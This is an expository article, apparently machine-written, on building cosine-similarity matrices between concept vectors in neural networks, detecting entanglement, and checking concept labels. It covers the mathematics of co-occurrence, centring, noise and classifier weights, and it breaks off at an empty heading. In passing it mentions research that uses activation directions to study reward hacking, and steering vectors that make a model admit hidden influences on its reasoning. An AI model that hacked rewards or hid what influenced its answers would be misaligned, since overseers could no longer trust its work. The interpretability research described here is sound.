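# Similarity matrices between concept vectors: detecting entanglement and checking whether a vector matches its label

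## What concept vectors are and how their similarity matrix is made

A concept vector is a direction inside a neural network that researchers take to stand for something people can name, such as the colour red, stripes or honesty. They find the direction from examples of the concept and name it after those examples. A similarity matrix is a table that compares many such directions in pairs. It is mainly used to find directions whose names are wrong or incomplete.

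In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a small image classifier on drawings in which every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red. They found the direction that separated pictures of red shapes from other pictures and labelled it "red", then did the same for "triangle". The two directions were almost as similar as two separate estimates of the red direction. The label "red" was too narrow, because the vector represented "triangle" just as much. Anyone who used it to measure the network's reliance on colour would also have measured its reliance on shape.

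### Finding the vector

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations. A layer with 512 outputs has a 512-dimensional activation space, and each input to the network gives one point in that space. Layers in image networks often produce a grid of numbers with a height, width and channels, and the analyst flattens this grid into one list.

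The analyst then needs a probe dataset, with a positive set of examples that show the concept and a negative set of examples that don't. For "striped", the positive set might hold photographs of striped objects and the negative set random photographs. The positive set can be small. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments with 30 pictures from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer. Analysts commonly use one of two methods to turn the two sets of activations into one direction.

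Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find a vector $v$ and a number $b$ such that $a \cdot v + b$ is positive when the activation $a$ comes from a positive example and negative when it comes from a negative one. The boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in many), and $v$ is perpendicular to it and points towards the positive examples. They called $v$ a concept activation vector, or CAV.

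The alternative needs no training. The analyst averages the activations of each set and subtracts:

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

This is the difference-in-means vector. *FastCAV* (2025) uses a close variant, which subtracts the mean of both sets pooled together instead of the negative mean. With $n^{+}$ positive and $n^{-}$ negative examples, a line of algebra gives

$$\mu^{+} - \mu_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{n^{-}}{n^{+}+n^{-}}\,(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$$

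so the variant changes the length of the vector and leaves its direction alone. Many authors use the name CAV for these vectors too. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, for example, list both formulas as ways of computing a CAV.

Work on language models mostly uses differences in means as concept vectors. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had a language model write 1,000 stories that express a concept and 1,000 that express its opposite. For each story, they averaged the activations over all tokens (word pieces) after the first fifty. They then averaged over the stories in each set and subtracted one mean from the other.

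The choice of negatives changes what the vector means. If the negatives are random photographs, a vector for "striped" represents striped as opposed to anything else. Using an opposite concept makes the vector represent a contrast, so Scherbakov and colleagues define each direction by a pair, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses one handwritten digit as the positive set and another as the negative set, so each vector describes how to turn the second digit into the first. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) subtracts the average over all 201 mathematical concepts in its collection from each concept's mean, so the other concepts serve as each one's background. Two vectors are comparable only if the analyst chose their negatives in the same way.

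It is less clear how much the choice of estimator matters. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, tested several estimators on images, tables and text and found that the resulting vectors were very similar. But Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work by Fong and Vedaldi in which the similarity between two concepts depended on how the vectors were made. In theory, two estimators could give very different vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction along which a network represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that best reads it out, although the gap between them closes if both vectors must have a length near 1. It is therefore safer to use one estimator for the whole matrix and, if the result matters, to recompute the matrix with the other.

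### The TCAV score and where the matrix came from

Kim and colleagues wanted the vectors for a further purpose, which was to measure whether a concept influences a network's answers. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), takes each input $x$ of a class such as "zebra" and checks what happens to the network's zebra output if the activation moves a tiny step along the concept vector. Let $g_l(x)$ be the activation of $x$ at layer $l$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the output for class $k$. The sensitivity of that output to concept $c$ is the slope along the vector,

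$$S_{c,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(g_l(x)) \cdot v_{c,l}$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this slope is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of inputs of class } k \text{ with a positive slope}}{\text{number of all inputs of class } k}$$

If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 usually means the concept has no consistent influence. The score uses only the sign of each slope, so a very weak slope counts as much as a steep one. Schnoor and colleagues show that when a concept has no real influence, the sign can keep flipping from run to run no matter how many examples the analyst collects.

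Any set of pictures, even a random one, gives a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted each vector, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random negatives each time, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5. Repeated fitting was later used in making the similarity matrix too.

They also noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often yield CAVs "that are far from orthogonal" (perpendicular). They considered this natural and made use of it by training a classifier directly on one concept against the other. Another result looks more like a warning. When they ranked pictures of stripes by closeness to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which they thought might relate to the ties or suits a CEO may wear.

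*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) traces the practice of comparing directions by angle to word vectors from 2013, where the angles between vectors matched relations between the meanings of words. Nicolson and colleagues added the use of this comparison as a check on labels, in a 2024 preprint that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They drew similarity matrices to look for evidence against the hypothesis that a CAV represents only the concept named on its probe dataset. They also listed nine earlier papers on images, several of them medical, that could have benefited from a check for entanglement.

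### The recipe

The analyst starts by choosing a layer. All the vectors in one matrix must come from the same layer, because entries in vectors from different layers refer to different things, and the vectors may not have the same number of entries. Nicolson and colleagues favoured layers near the end of the network and concentrated on vectors whose classifiers were right on at least 90% of held-out examples. If a layer barely represents a concept, there is little point in asking what else the concept's vector means. Making a matrix for each of several layers is better than making only one, since a concept's direction and neighbours can be different in later layers.

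Next come the repeated fits. Nicolson and colleagues made 30 vectors per concept, each with the same positive set and a different random negative set. They then compared vectors by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where $u \cdot v$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The value is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Anyone who works from *Explaining Explainability* itself should know that its appendix prints a plus sign between the two lengths, where a product belongs. For vectors of length 1 the misprinted formula would halve every cosine. The next line of the appendix gives the correct result for such vectors, the plain dot product, so this looks like a slip of typesetting only. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in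 *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, print the standard formula.

Each entry of the matrix is an average. For concepts $i$ and $j$ with $R$ vectors each, it is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r \neq s} \cos\left(v_i^{\,r}, v_j^{\,s}\right)$$

where $r$ and $s$ number the negative sets. With 30 vectors per concept, that makes 870 cosines behind every entry. The sum leaves out pairs with $r = s$. Two vectors fitted against the same random pictures share the accidents of that sample, and those accidents would count as similarity between the concepts.

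The same formula with $i = j$ gives the diagonal. Each diagonal entry is a concept's self-similarity, which is the mean cosine between separate estimates of that concept's vector. In an ordinary table of cosines, the diagonal is uninformative because it compares each vector with itself and always gives 1. The other entries should be interpreted relative to the self-similarities. For example, an entry of 0.4 means a near-complete overlap if both concepts have a self-similarity of 0.45, but only a partial overlap if both have a self-similarity of 0.99.

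Scherbakov and colleagues measured how self-similarity grows with data. Two vectors from separate samples of 8 stories per side had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine rose to 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories, and to 0.994 to 0.995 between two halves of the full thousand. Yet the 8-story vectors ranked an unseen story with the concept above one without it 81 to 93% of the time. So good classification does not guarantee a stable direction, and a matrix built from a handful of examples per concept can show similarities much closer to zero than they should be.

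To measure self-similarity, Scherbakov and colleagues changed all the examples between one estimate and the next, while Nicolson and colleagues change only the negatives. A high value on the diagonal of Nicolson and colleagues' matrix therefore shows that the choice of random pictures did not matter much, but it does not test the positive set. If all the "striped" photographs happened to show zebras, 30 fits would still give nearly the same zebra direction. This gap matters because Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for one concept, made from different probe datasets, had low cosine similarity. Where there are enough positive examples, splitting them into halves gives a stricter test.

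The size of the negative set is easier to choose. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random negative examples, so doubling N halves the variance. For stable directions, they recommend the difference in means because it had the lowest variance for a given amount of compute. They report that it runs about 46 times faster than logistic regression, a common linear classifier. Random negatives are usually easy to get, so each of the 30 fits can have its own large set.

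The last step is to order the rows and columns so that related concepts, such as colours or shapes, sit together, and to draw the table as a heat map. Reordering doesn't change the numbers, but it makes groups visible as blocks. In a matrix for photographs of celebrities, Erogullari and colleagues found a block that included "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open".

An entry's size can be compared with the cosine between two random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space of many dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the typical size of this cosine as $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or about 0.05 for 384 dimensions. For the two language models that Gangloff studied most, it is about 0.017 and 0.014. An entry of 0.1 in a large network is therefore much larger than chance would typically produce,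 though it may still be too small to matter.

### Two definitions of entanglement

Researchers call two concepts entangled when the vector for one also involves the other, but they do not all use the term in the same way.

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement by activations. The vector $v_1$ of concept 1 is entangled with concept 2 if every positive example of concept 2 scores higher on $v_1$ than every negative example of concept 2:

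$$a_2^{+} \cdot v_1 > a_2^{-} \cdot v_1 \quad \text{for all } a_2^{+} \text{ and } a_2^{-}$$

Read literally, this definition is almost never met. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples there are 2,500 comparisons, and a single one in the wrong order breaks the condition. Most vectors would fail it even for their own concept, because passing requires a threshold that separates the two sets without a mistake, and Nicolson and colleagues note that their classifiers typically reach only 80 to 95% accuracy. In their experiments they compared the whole distributions of scores instead. A graded version of the definition uses the share of comparisons that come out in the right order. This share is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and must be exactly 1 to meet the literal definition.

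Erogullari and colleagues call two concepts entangled if their vectors have similar orientations, as measured by cosine similarity. Values near 1 mean strong entanglement, and values near −1 mean a strong inverse relation. The similarity matrix directly measures entanglement in this sense.

For difference-in-means vectors the two definitions are close relatives. If $v_2 = \mu_2^{+} - \mu_2^{-}$, then

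$$v_1 \cdot v_2 = v_1 \cdot \mu_2^{+} - v_1 \cdot \mu_2^{-}$$

and the right-hand side is the average score of concept 2's positive examples on $v_1$ minus the average score of its negative examples. A cosine above zero thus means that concept 2 raises the score on vector 1 on average. It does not tell how much the two sets of scores overlap, which depends on their spread. For vectors from a trained classifier even this link is missing.

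The definitions also differ in symmetry. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so "dog" is as similar to "animal" as "animal" is to "dog". Similarity measured by activations can be asymmetric. Pictures of dogs may nearly all score high on the animal vector, while pictures of animals, most of them not dogs, score unevenly on the dog vector. Cosine similarity can also be misleading when two directions overlap but their concepts never appear together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) calls this "unrealized overlap" and proposes weighting the overlap of two features by how strongly both are active on real inputs. High cosine similarity is good evidence that two vectors would be hard to tell apart in use, but whether they actually interfere also depends on the data.

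### A matrix by hand

A toy example with two neurons and three concepts is small enough to work through completely. Suppose the mean activations of the positive sets are (4, 8) for red, (5, 7) for triangle and (5, 1) for striped. There are two random negative sets, A with mean (1, 4) and B with mean (2, 4). Subtracting gives two difference-in-means vectors per concept:

| Concept | Against set A | Against set B |
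|---|---|---|
| red | (3, 4) | (2, 4) |
| triangle | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |
| striped | (4, −3) | (3, −3) |

The three vectors for set A all have length 5. Those for set B have lengths of about 4.47, 4.24 and 4.24. For red and triangle, the recipe allows two pairs. Red from A with triangle from B gives (9 + 12)/(5 × 4.24) = 0.99. Red from B with triangle from A gives (8 + 12)/(4.47 × 5) = 0.89. Their average, 0.94, goes into the matrix. The self-similarity of red is the cosine of its own two vectors, (6 + 16)/(5 × 4.47) = 0.98. The other entries follow in the same way:

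| | red | triangle | striped |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.98 | 0.94 | −0.16 |
| triangle | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| striped | −0.16 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

The "red" vector is nearly as close to the "triangle" vector as it is to another estimate of the "red" vector, so the label "red" is doubtful. The "striped" vector is not close to either.

With forty concepts there are 780 different pairs, and it helps to have a single number for each concept or for the whole table. Erogullari and colleagues define the orthogonality of a concept as one minus the mean absolute cosine with all the others:

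$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(v_i, v_j)|$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts. A value of 1 means that the vector is perpendicular to every other, and 0 that it lies along the same line as all of them. In the toy matrix, red has 1 − (0.94 + 0.16)/2 = 0.45, triangle 0.46 and striped 0.85, with an average of 0.59.

The root-mean-square overlap describes the table as a whole:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos^2(v_i, v_j)}$$

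The overlap, a single number summarizing the matrix, is based on the penalty that Erogullari and colleagues use to push vectors apart. For vectors of length 1, that penalty is the sum of the squared cosines off the diagonal. Squaring gives cosines far from zero more weight than those near it. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.02 in 2,048. The toy matrix's overlap of 0.56 is therefore below chance in two dimensions, but the same value would be far above chance in a real layer with 2,048. The overlap is hard to interpret unless the author also gives the number of dimensions.

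An average can also obscure a single pair of very similar vectors. In a matrix of forty unrelated concepts, two identical vectors would lower the orthogonality of each by only 1/39, or about 0.03, so the largest absolute cosine is worth reporting beside the average. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) tested whether the mean, smallest or largest similarity among the concepts in a combination predicted a model's errors on that combination, and most such measures did in most settings.

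### Two separate questions about a label

A label can fail in two ways, and the matrix is more useful for detecting one than the other. One failure is that the vector contains other concepts besides the one it is named for, as the red vector contained "triangle". The off-diagonal entries can reveal this only for concepts the analyst included, so without a vector for "triangle", the matrix cannot show that "red" contains it.

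A vector may also fail to represent the concept on its label, and the matrix offers only indirect evidence of this. Low self-similarity is a bad sign, since a direction that changes with every sample can hardly represent anything, but high self-similarity proves little, because a vector can be stable and still represent the wrong concept. A vector's similarity to other vectors sometimes reveals that it is mislabelled. In a study of skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors for opposite medical findings were often closer to each other than to any other vector, and they concluded that the vectors probably did not represent the findings on their labels.

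People can disagree about what it means for a vector to represent its concept. A vector may detect the concept in an input, or adding it to the activations may make the network express the concept, but a vector that does one doesn't necessarily do the other. Gangloff calls these reading and writing. For mathematical concepts, he found that the reading vector was almost perpendicular to the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name.

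## Why two concept vectors point in similar directions: the mathematics

A high cosine between two concept vectors may come from the network, but it may also come from the examples, the choice of negatives or the arithmetic of averaging. A simple model of an activation is enough to tell these causes apart. Suppose each concept $k$ is either present in an input ($y_k = 1$) or absent ($y_k = 0$), and a present concept adds a fixed vector $e_k$, its effect, to the activation:

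$$a = m + \sum_k y_k\, e_k + \varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is a baseline common to all inputs and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to the concepts. Real networks are only roughly additive, so the numbers below indicate the sign and rough size of each influence. Calculations without a named source follow directly from this model and are not published results.

### Concepts that occur together

Subtracting the mean activation of the negative set from that of the positive set cancels the baseline and, with enough examples, the noise. For concept 1 this leaves

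$$v_1 = e_1 + \sum_{k \neq 1} g_{1k}\, e_k, \qquad g_{1k} = P(y_k = 1 \mid y_1 = 1) - P(y_k = 1 \mid y_1 = 0)$$

The vector is the concept's own effect plus a share of every other concept's effect. The share $g_{1k}$ is the frequency of concept $k$ in the positive set minus its frequency in the negative set.

Suppose half of all pictures show something red and half show something round. Of the red pictures, 80% also show something round, and of the others only 20% do. The gap is 0.6 in both directions. If the two effects are perpendicular and have length 1, the "red" vector is (1, 0.6), the "round" vector is (0.6, 1), and

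$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{0.6 + 0.6}{1 + 0.36} = \frac{1.2}{1.36} = 0.88$$

The network in this example keeps the two concepts perfectly separate, yet the matrix shows them as nearly the same. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) describes this effect for directions computed from group means, which become more similar when the concepts are correlated, even if the underlying effects are orthogonal. When the gap is $g$ both ways, the cosine is $2g/(1+g^2)$, which is slightly less than $2g$ for small $g$. A gap of 0.1 gives a cosine of 0.20, and 0.3 gives 0.55.

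The lengths of the effects matter too. If the effect of "round" is three times as long as that of "red", the vector labelled "red" becomes (1, 1.8). Its cosine is 0.87 with the effect of "round" and only 0.49 with the effect of "red", so its label is wrong. This is hard to detect from the similarity matrix, where the entry for the pair rises only from 0.88 to 0.95.

One vector can also be more contaminated than the other. For example, in a set of portraits, half the people might be men and a tenth might wear neckties, all of them men. Men then make up 100% of the people with neckties and 44% of those without, a gap of 0.56. Neckties appear on 20% of the men and none of the women, a gap of 0.20. If the two effects are perpendicular and equally long, the "necktie" vector therefore contains 0.56 of the male effect, while the "male" vector contains 0.20 of the necktie effect. The vector for the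 rarer concept is generally the more contaminated one, but the matrix has only one cosine for the pair, here 0.65, which doesn't show which vector that is.

These gaps are properties of the probe dataset, which may differ from the network's training data. If most of the "striped" photographs show zebras, the vector contains most of the zebra effect, even if stripes and zebras rarely appear together elsewhere. An analyst can close a gap by choosing negatives that contain the other concept as often as the positives do. This works for one or two known confounders but is impractical for forty.

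Joint regression does the same job with arithmetic. It fits the effects of all concepts at once, so that each estimate allows for the others. Zhou and Gerych use the formula

$$B = \left(\frac{Y^\top Y}{n} + \alpha I\right)^{-1} \frac{Y^\top Z}{n}$$

where $Y$ has a row for each of the $n$ examples and a column for each concept's label, $Z$ has the activations as rows, and both have had their column averages subtracted. The last factor contains the ordinary mean differences, up to scale. The inverse in front of it unmixes them, and row $k$ of $B$ is the estimate of $e_k$. The number $\alpha$ is a ridge penalty, which stabilizes the result when labels are rare or strongly correlated.

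With $\alpha = 0$, the regression recovers exactly perpendicular effects in the red and round example. At $\alpha = 0.05$, their cosine is 0.28, because the penalty stops the regression from fully unmixing the labels. If every red shape is a triangle and every triangle is red, two columns of $Y$ are identical, so no regression can separate the effects and the analyst needs new pictures.

Joint regression also requires a label for every concept on every example, and it controls only for the listed concepts, as Zhou and Gerych note. An omitted concept that co-occurs with two listed ones still makes their vectors more similar. In their data, joint regression lowered the root-mean-square overlap from 0.171 to 0.111, so co-occurrence among the listed concepts explained only part of the overlap.

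Erogullari and colleagues attribute entanglement mainly to training each vector separately on correlated labels. The formula for $v_1$ supports this explanation, but separate training is only one of several possible causes.

### Concepts that exclude each other

Some concepts never occur together, such as the possible colours of a single shape. Suppose every example has exactly one of $k$ equally common concepts, with perpendicular effects of equal length. The negatives for one concept are then examples of the others, so

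$$v_i = e_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(v_i, v_j) = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The cosine is −0.5 for three exclusive concepts and −0.2 for six. With only two it is −1, because "red as opposed to blue" is by construction the reverse of "blue as opposed to red". Entries among $k$ exclusive concepts should therefore be compared with $-1/(k-1)$ rather than with zero, and a block of moderately negative entries among colours doesn't mean the network treats colours as opposites.

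This makes the skin-lesion result of Nicolson and colleagues more puzzling. They found that the vectors for opposite medical findings were close together, although exclusion should push them apart. Something else must have outweighed exclusion, perhaps a negative set that all the vectors share.

### A shared negative set

Analysts often subtract the same negatives from every concept. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the mean activations of two positive sets and $\nu$ that of the shared negative set, and suppose all three are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

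$$\cos(\mu_1 - \nu,\ \mu_2 - \nu) = \frac{\nu \cdot \nu}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

The concepts share only the negative mean that the analyst subtracted from them. If that mean is twice as long as the others, the cosine rises to 0.8. The cosine also rises if all the positive sets share something that the negatives lack. For example, if the positives are photographs of single objects and the negatives are random scenes, every vector partly represents "a single object in the middle of the picture".

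Drawing a different random negative set for each fit does not help, because all the sets come from one pool and have nearly the same mean. An analyst can detect the problem by adding vectors to the matrix for a few arbitrary positive sets of the same general kind, such as random single-object photographs. If those vectors also have cosines of 0.5 with everything else, 0.5 is the baseline of that matrix.

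Comparing raw means without subtracting anything is worse. Many image networks contain layers whose outputs are never negative, so all of such a layer's activations point into the same corner of the space. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) simulated all-positive data and found that the average cosine settled at a clearly positive value as the number of dimensions grew. For independent entries with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this value is about $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, or 0.5 when the standard deviation equals the mean. Standardizing the entries removed the bias. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reports more generally that the average cosine approaches 1 when the mean of the data is far from the origin, and is 0 when the mean is zero, whatever the shape of the data.

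### Centring

Subtracting the average over all concepts, as Gangloff does, removes what the concepts share. Brain researchers took the same step, which some of them call "cocktail blank normalization", before correlating patterns of brain activity. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) describe it in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*.

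Centring has a side effect. The $K$ centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. That squared length consists of $K$ squared lengths, which are positive, and all the dot products between different vectors, which must cancel them. If the vectors are equally long, the average cosine off the diagonal is exactly

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

and if their lengths differ somewhat, it is close to that. For Gangloff's 201 mathematical concepts this is −0.005, which is negligible. For a matrix of five concepts it is −0.25, and an analyst who didn't expect it might take the whole table for evidence of opposition.

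Centring also makes every entry depend on the other concepts in the list. Suppose the means for "dog" and "cat" each consist of a shared animal part and an individual part of equal length, which gives a raw cosine of 0.5. If half the concepts in a long list are animals and the others are unrelated, centring removes half of the animal part and the cosine drops to about 0.2. If all the concepts are animals, it drops to just under zero. All three values are correct, but they measure different things, and two centred matrices are comparable only if they contain the same concepts.

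### Estimation noise

The causes so far shift a cosine up or down. Noise in the estimates shrinks it towards zero. Write an estimated vector as the true one plus an error, $\hat v_i = v_i + n_i$. In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true vectors, so they hardly change the dot product of two estimates. They do make both estimates longer. The self-similarity of concept $i$ is then about

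$$r_i = \frac{\|v_i\|^2}{\|v_i\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}_i}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the total variance, the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. Wenkmann and Garreau and Schnoor and colleagues measure the noise of a CAV by this quantity. The same reasoning gives the cosine between two different concepts:

$$\text{observed cosine} \approx \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{r_i\, r_j}$$

Dividing an entry by the square root of the product of the two self-similarities undoes the shrinkage. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. An entry of 0.4 becomes 0.89 if both self-similarities are 0.45, and stays at 0.40 if both are 0.99.

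The self-similarities that Scherbakov and colleagues measured allow a rough check of the noise model. Given their value for 8 stories per side, the formula for $r_i$ predicts 0.92 with 128 stories, which is within the range they found, and 0.98 with 500, which is slightly too low. In a matrix made from 8 stories per concept, a true cosine of 0.5 would appear as roughly 0.2.

When self-similarities are low, the correction magnifies every error and can even return values above 1. It also assumes that the diagonal includes all of the noise. Nicolson and colleagues' diagonal leaves out noise from chance features of the positive set, so their self-similarities would be too high and the corrected cosines too low.

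### Overlap in the network itself

Even after the analyst has dealt with the other causes of similarity, the two effects $e_1$ and $e_2$ may not be perpendicular. Most people have this cause in mind when they look at a similarity matrix, because it is the only one in which the network itself represents the concepts along overlapping directions.

A network may have to use overlapping directions, because a space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ perpendicular ones and the network may represent many more concepts than that. But the lack of space forces very little overlap. By the Welch bound, the root-mean-square cosine between $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions is at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$. With 10,000 concepts in 512 dimensions, this minimum is 0.043, about the same as for random directions. Lack of space therefore cannot by itself explain an entry of 0.6, although a network might still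 place particular concepts close together.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analyze a mathematical model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next word of a text. A network learns to predict that word by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. They argue that this training tends to make the representations of independent concepts nearly perpendicular. If so, a large entry in the similarity matrix is surprising, and needs explaining, only when the two concepts are independent. Their model covers the final step of a language model, where it compares its representation of the text with a vector for each possible next word. It applies less directly to the middle layers, where analysts usually make concept vectors.

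The similarity matrix alone can't distinguish real overlap from overlap due to co-occurrence. Joint regression comes closest to separating them, but some of the overlap that remains may be due to unlabelled concepts.

### How large a cosine arises by chance

The typical chance cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$ is the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions. If all directions are equally likely, the mean cosine is 0 and the mean squared cosine is $1/d$, because the squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1 and each has the same share on average. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and gives a standard deviation of 0.036 for 768 dimensions, with over 99.7% of random pairs within ±0.108. In a matrix of forty concepts, about two of the 780 pairs should fall outside that range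 by chance.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes vectors meant to make a language model admit when a hint in the question had influenced its answer, one vector for each of four kinds of hint. In the largest model tested, three of the four vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, against 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. In the same model, two ways of building what should be the same vector, one from the model's own answers and one from written templates, gave a cosine of 0.80. The vectors for the most similar pair of hints were therefore about as close as two versions of one vector.

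The figure $1/\sqrt{d}$ is usually too optimistic, meaning that it makes ordinary entries look remarkable. It assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, and they seldom do. If a few directions carry most of the variance, the difference between any two groups of examples tends to lie along those directions, and unrelated vectors come out similar. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper from quantum computing, treats the same geometric problem and replaces the full dimension by an effective one. For activations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the table of variances and covariances of their entries, a short calculation gives

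$$\text{chance level} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses this quantity under the name participation ratio. It equals $d$ if all directions vary equally and 1 if all the variance lies along a single line.

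If one direction in a 768-dimensional space has a variance of 100 and all the others have a variance of 1, the effective dimension is only 70. The typical cosine between two random vectors is then 0.12 instead of 0.036, so an ordinary pair would exceed the threshold of 0.108.

The most direct remedy is to measure the chance level. The analyst splits random examples into arbitrary "positive" and "negative" sets, computes concept vectors from them in the usual way, and measures the cosines between those vectors. Simulated data with the same covariance as the activations can also be used, but unlike shuffled real examples, it requires a good covariance estimate. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) tested a common estimator that pulls the covariance towards equal variance in all directions. On structureless data with uneven variance, this estimator made one of the paper's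 statistics 2.4 to 5.1 standard deviations too high.

### Classifier weights and mean differences

The formulas above are for differences in means. A similarity matrix made from the weights of trained classifiers can look quite different.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the difference between patterns and filters in recordings of brain activity. A *pattern* describes how a signal appears in the data, and a *filter* describes how to combine the data to extract that signal. They differ because a good filter must also cancel noise. Suppose one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second sensor from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The signal is present only in the first sensor, so its pattern is (1, 0). Someone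 who read the filter's weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the second sensor records it too.

Their main example has two groups with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the groups differ only in the first measurement. The noise in the two measurements is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it gives twice as much weight to the measurement that contains no information about the groups. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the group label, compared with 0.83 for the first measurement alone. The cosine between the filter (1, 2) and the pattern (1, 0) is only 0.45.

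Haufe and colleagues also give a conversion. For a single filter $w$ and data with covariance $\Sigma_x$, the pattern is proportional to

$$\Sigma_x\, w$$

The filter and the pattern point in the same direction if the measurements are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues consider uncorrelated measurements very unlikely in real brain data, and the same is probably true of network activations.

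In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this argument to concept vectors. They called a classifier's weights a filter-CAV and proposed using a pattern-CAV instead. For yes-or-no concept labels, they showed that the pattern-CAV equals the difference in means. They also proved that rescaling the activations changes the filter in the wrong direction. Multiplying one entry of every activation by 10 also multiplies the concept's effect on that entry by 10, but it divides the entry's weight in an unpenalized logistic regression by 10. If the effect and the filter both pointed along (1, 1), scaling the first entry this way would change them to (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), with a cosine of 0.20.

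They tested both kinds of vector in image networks on concepts whose true direction they could measure. For example, they stamped a date and time on some photographs of skin lesions and compared each one's activations with and without the stamp. The pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the filter-CAV in every convolutional layer of one network, and on all three datasets with such controlled concepts. The filter-CAV was better at separating examples with the concept from those without it, as the theory predicts.

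The difference can be large in a similarity matrix. If two concepts have perpendicular patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the noise in the two entries has equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the best filters are proportional to (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Their cosine is −0.8. The matrix would show strong opposition between concepts that are perpendicular in the network, only because each filter subtracts half of the other entry to cancel the noise they share.

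Mean differences are not always better than classifier weights. Pahde and colleagues' proof that noise leaves the pattern-CAV unchanged on average assumes that the noise is independent of the concept label. A co-occurring concept is not independent of the label, so it directly affects the difference in means. A classifier may give it much less weight. In the example of red and round, with a noise variance of 0.04 in each direction, the "red" classifier can detect redness almost entirely from the red direction, and its weights are proportional to (1, 0.12). The cosine between the two filters is then 0.24, compared with 0.88 for the mean differences. With a noise variance of 1, roundness becomes useful evidence for redness and the cosine between the filters rises to 0.82.

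Mean differences mix in whatever co-occurs with a concept, while classifier weights mix in whatever helps to cancel noise. Wenkmann and Garreau nevertheless found that several estimators gave very similar vectors. Regularization may be part of the reason, because a strong penalty on the size of a classifier's weights limits how much they can cancel noise. As the penalty grows, their direction approaches that of the difference in means.

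### Perpendicular does not mean independent

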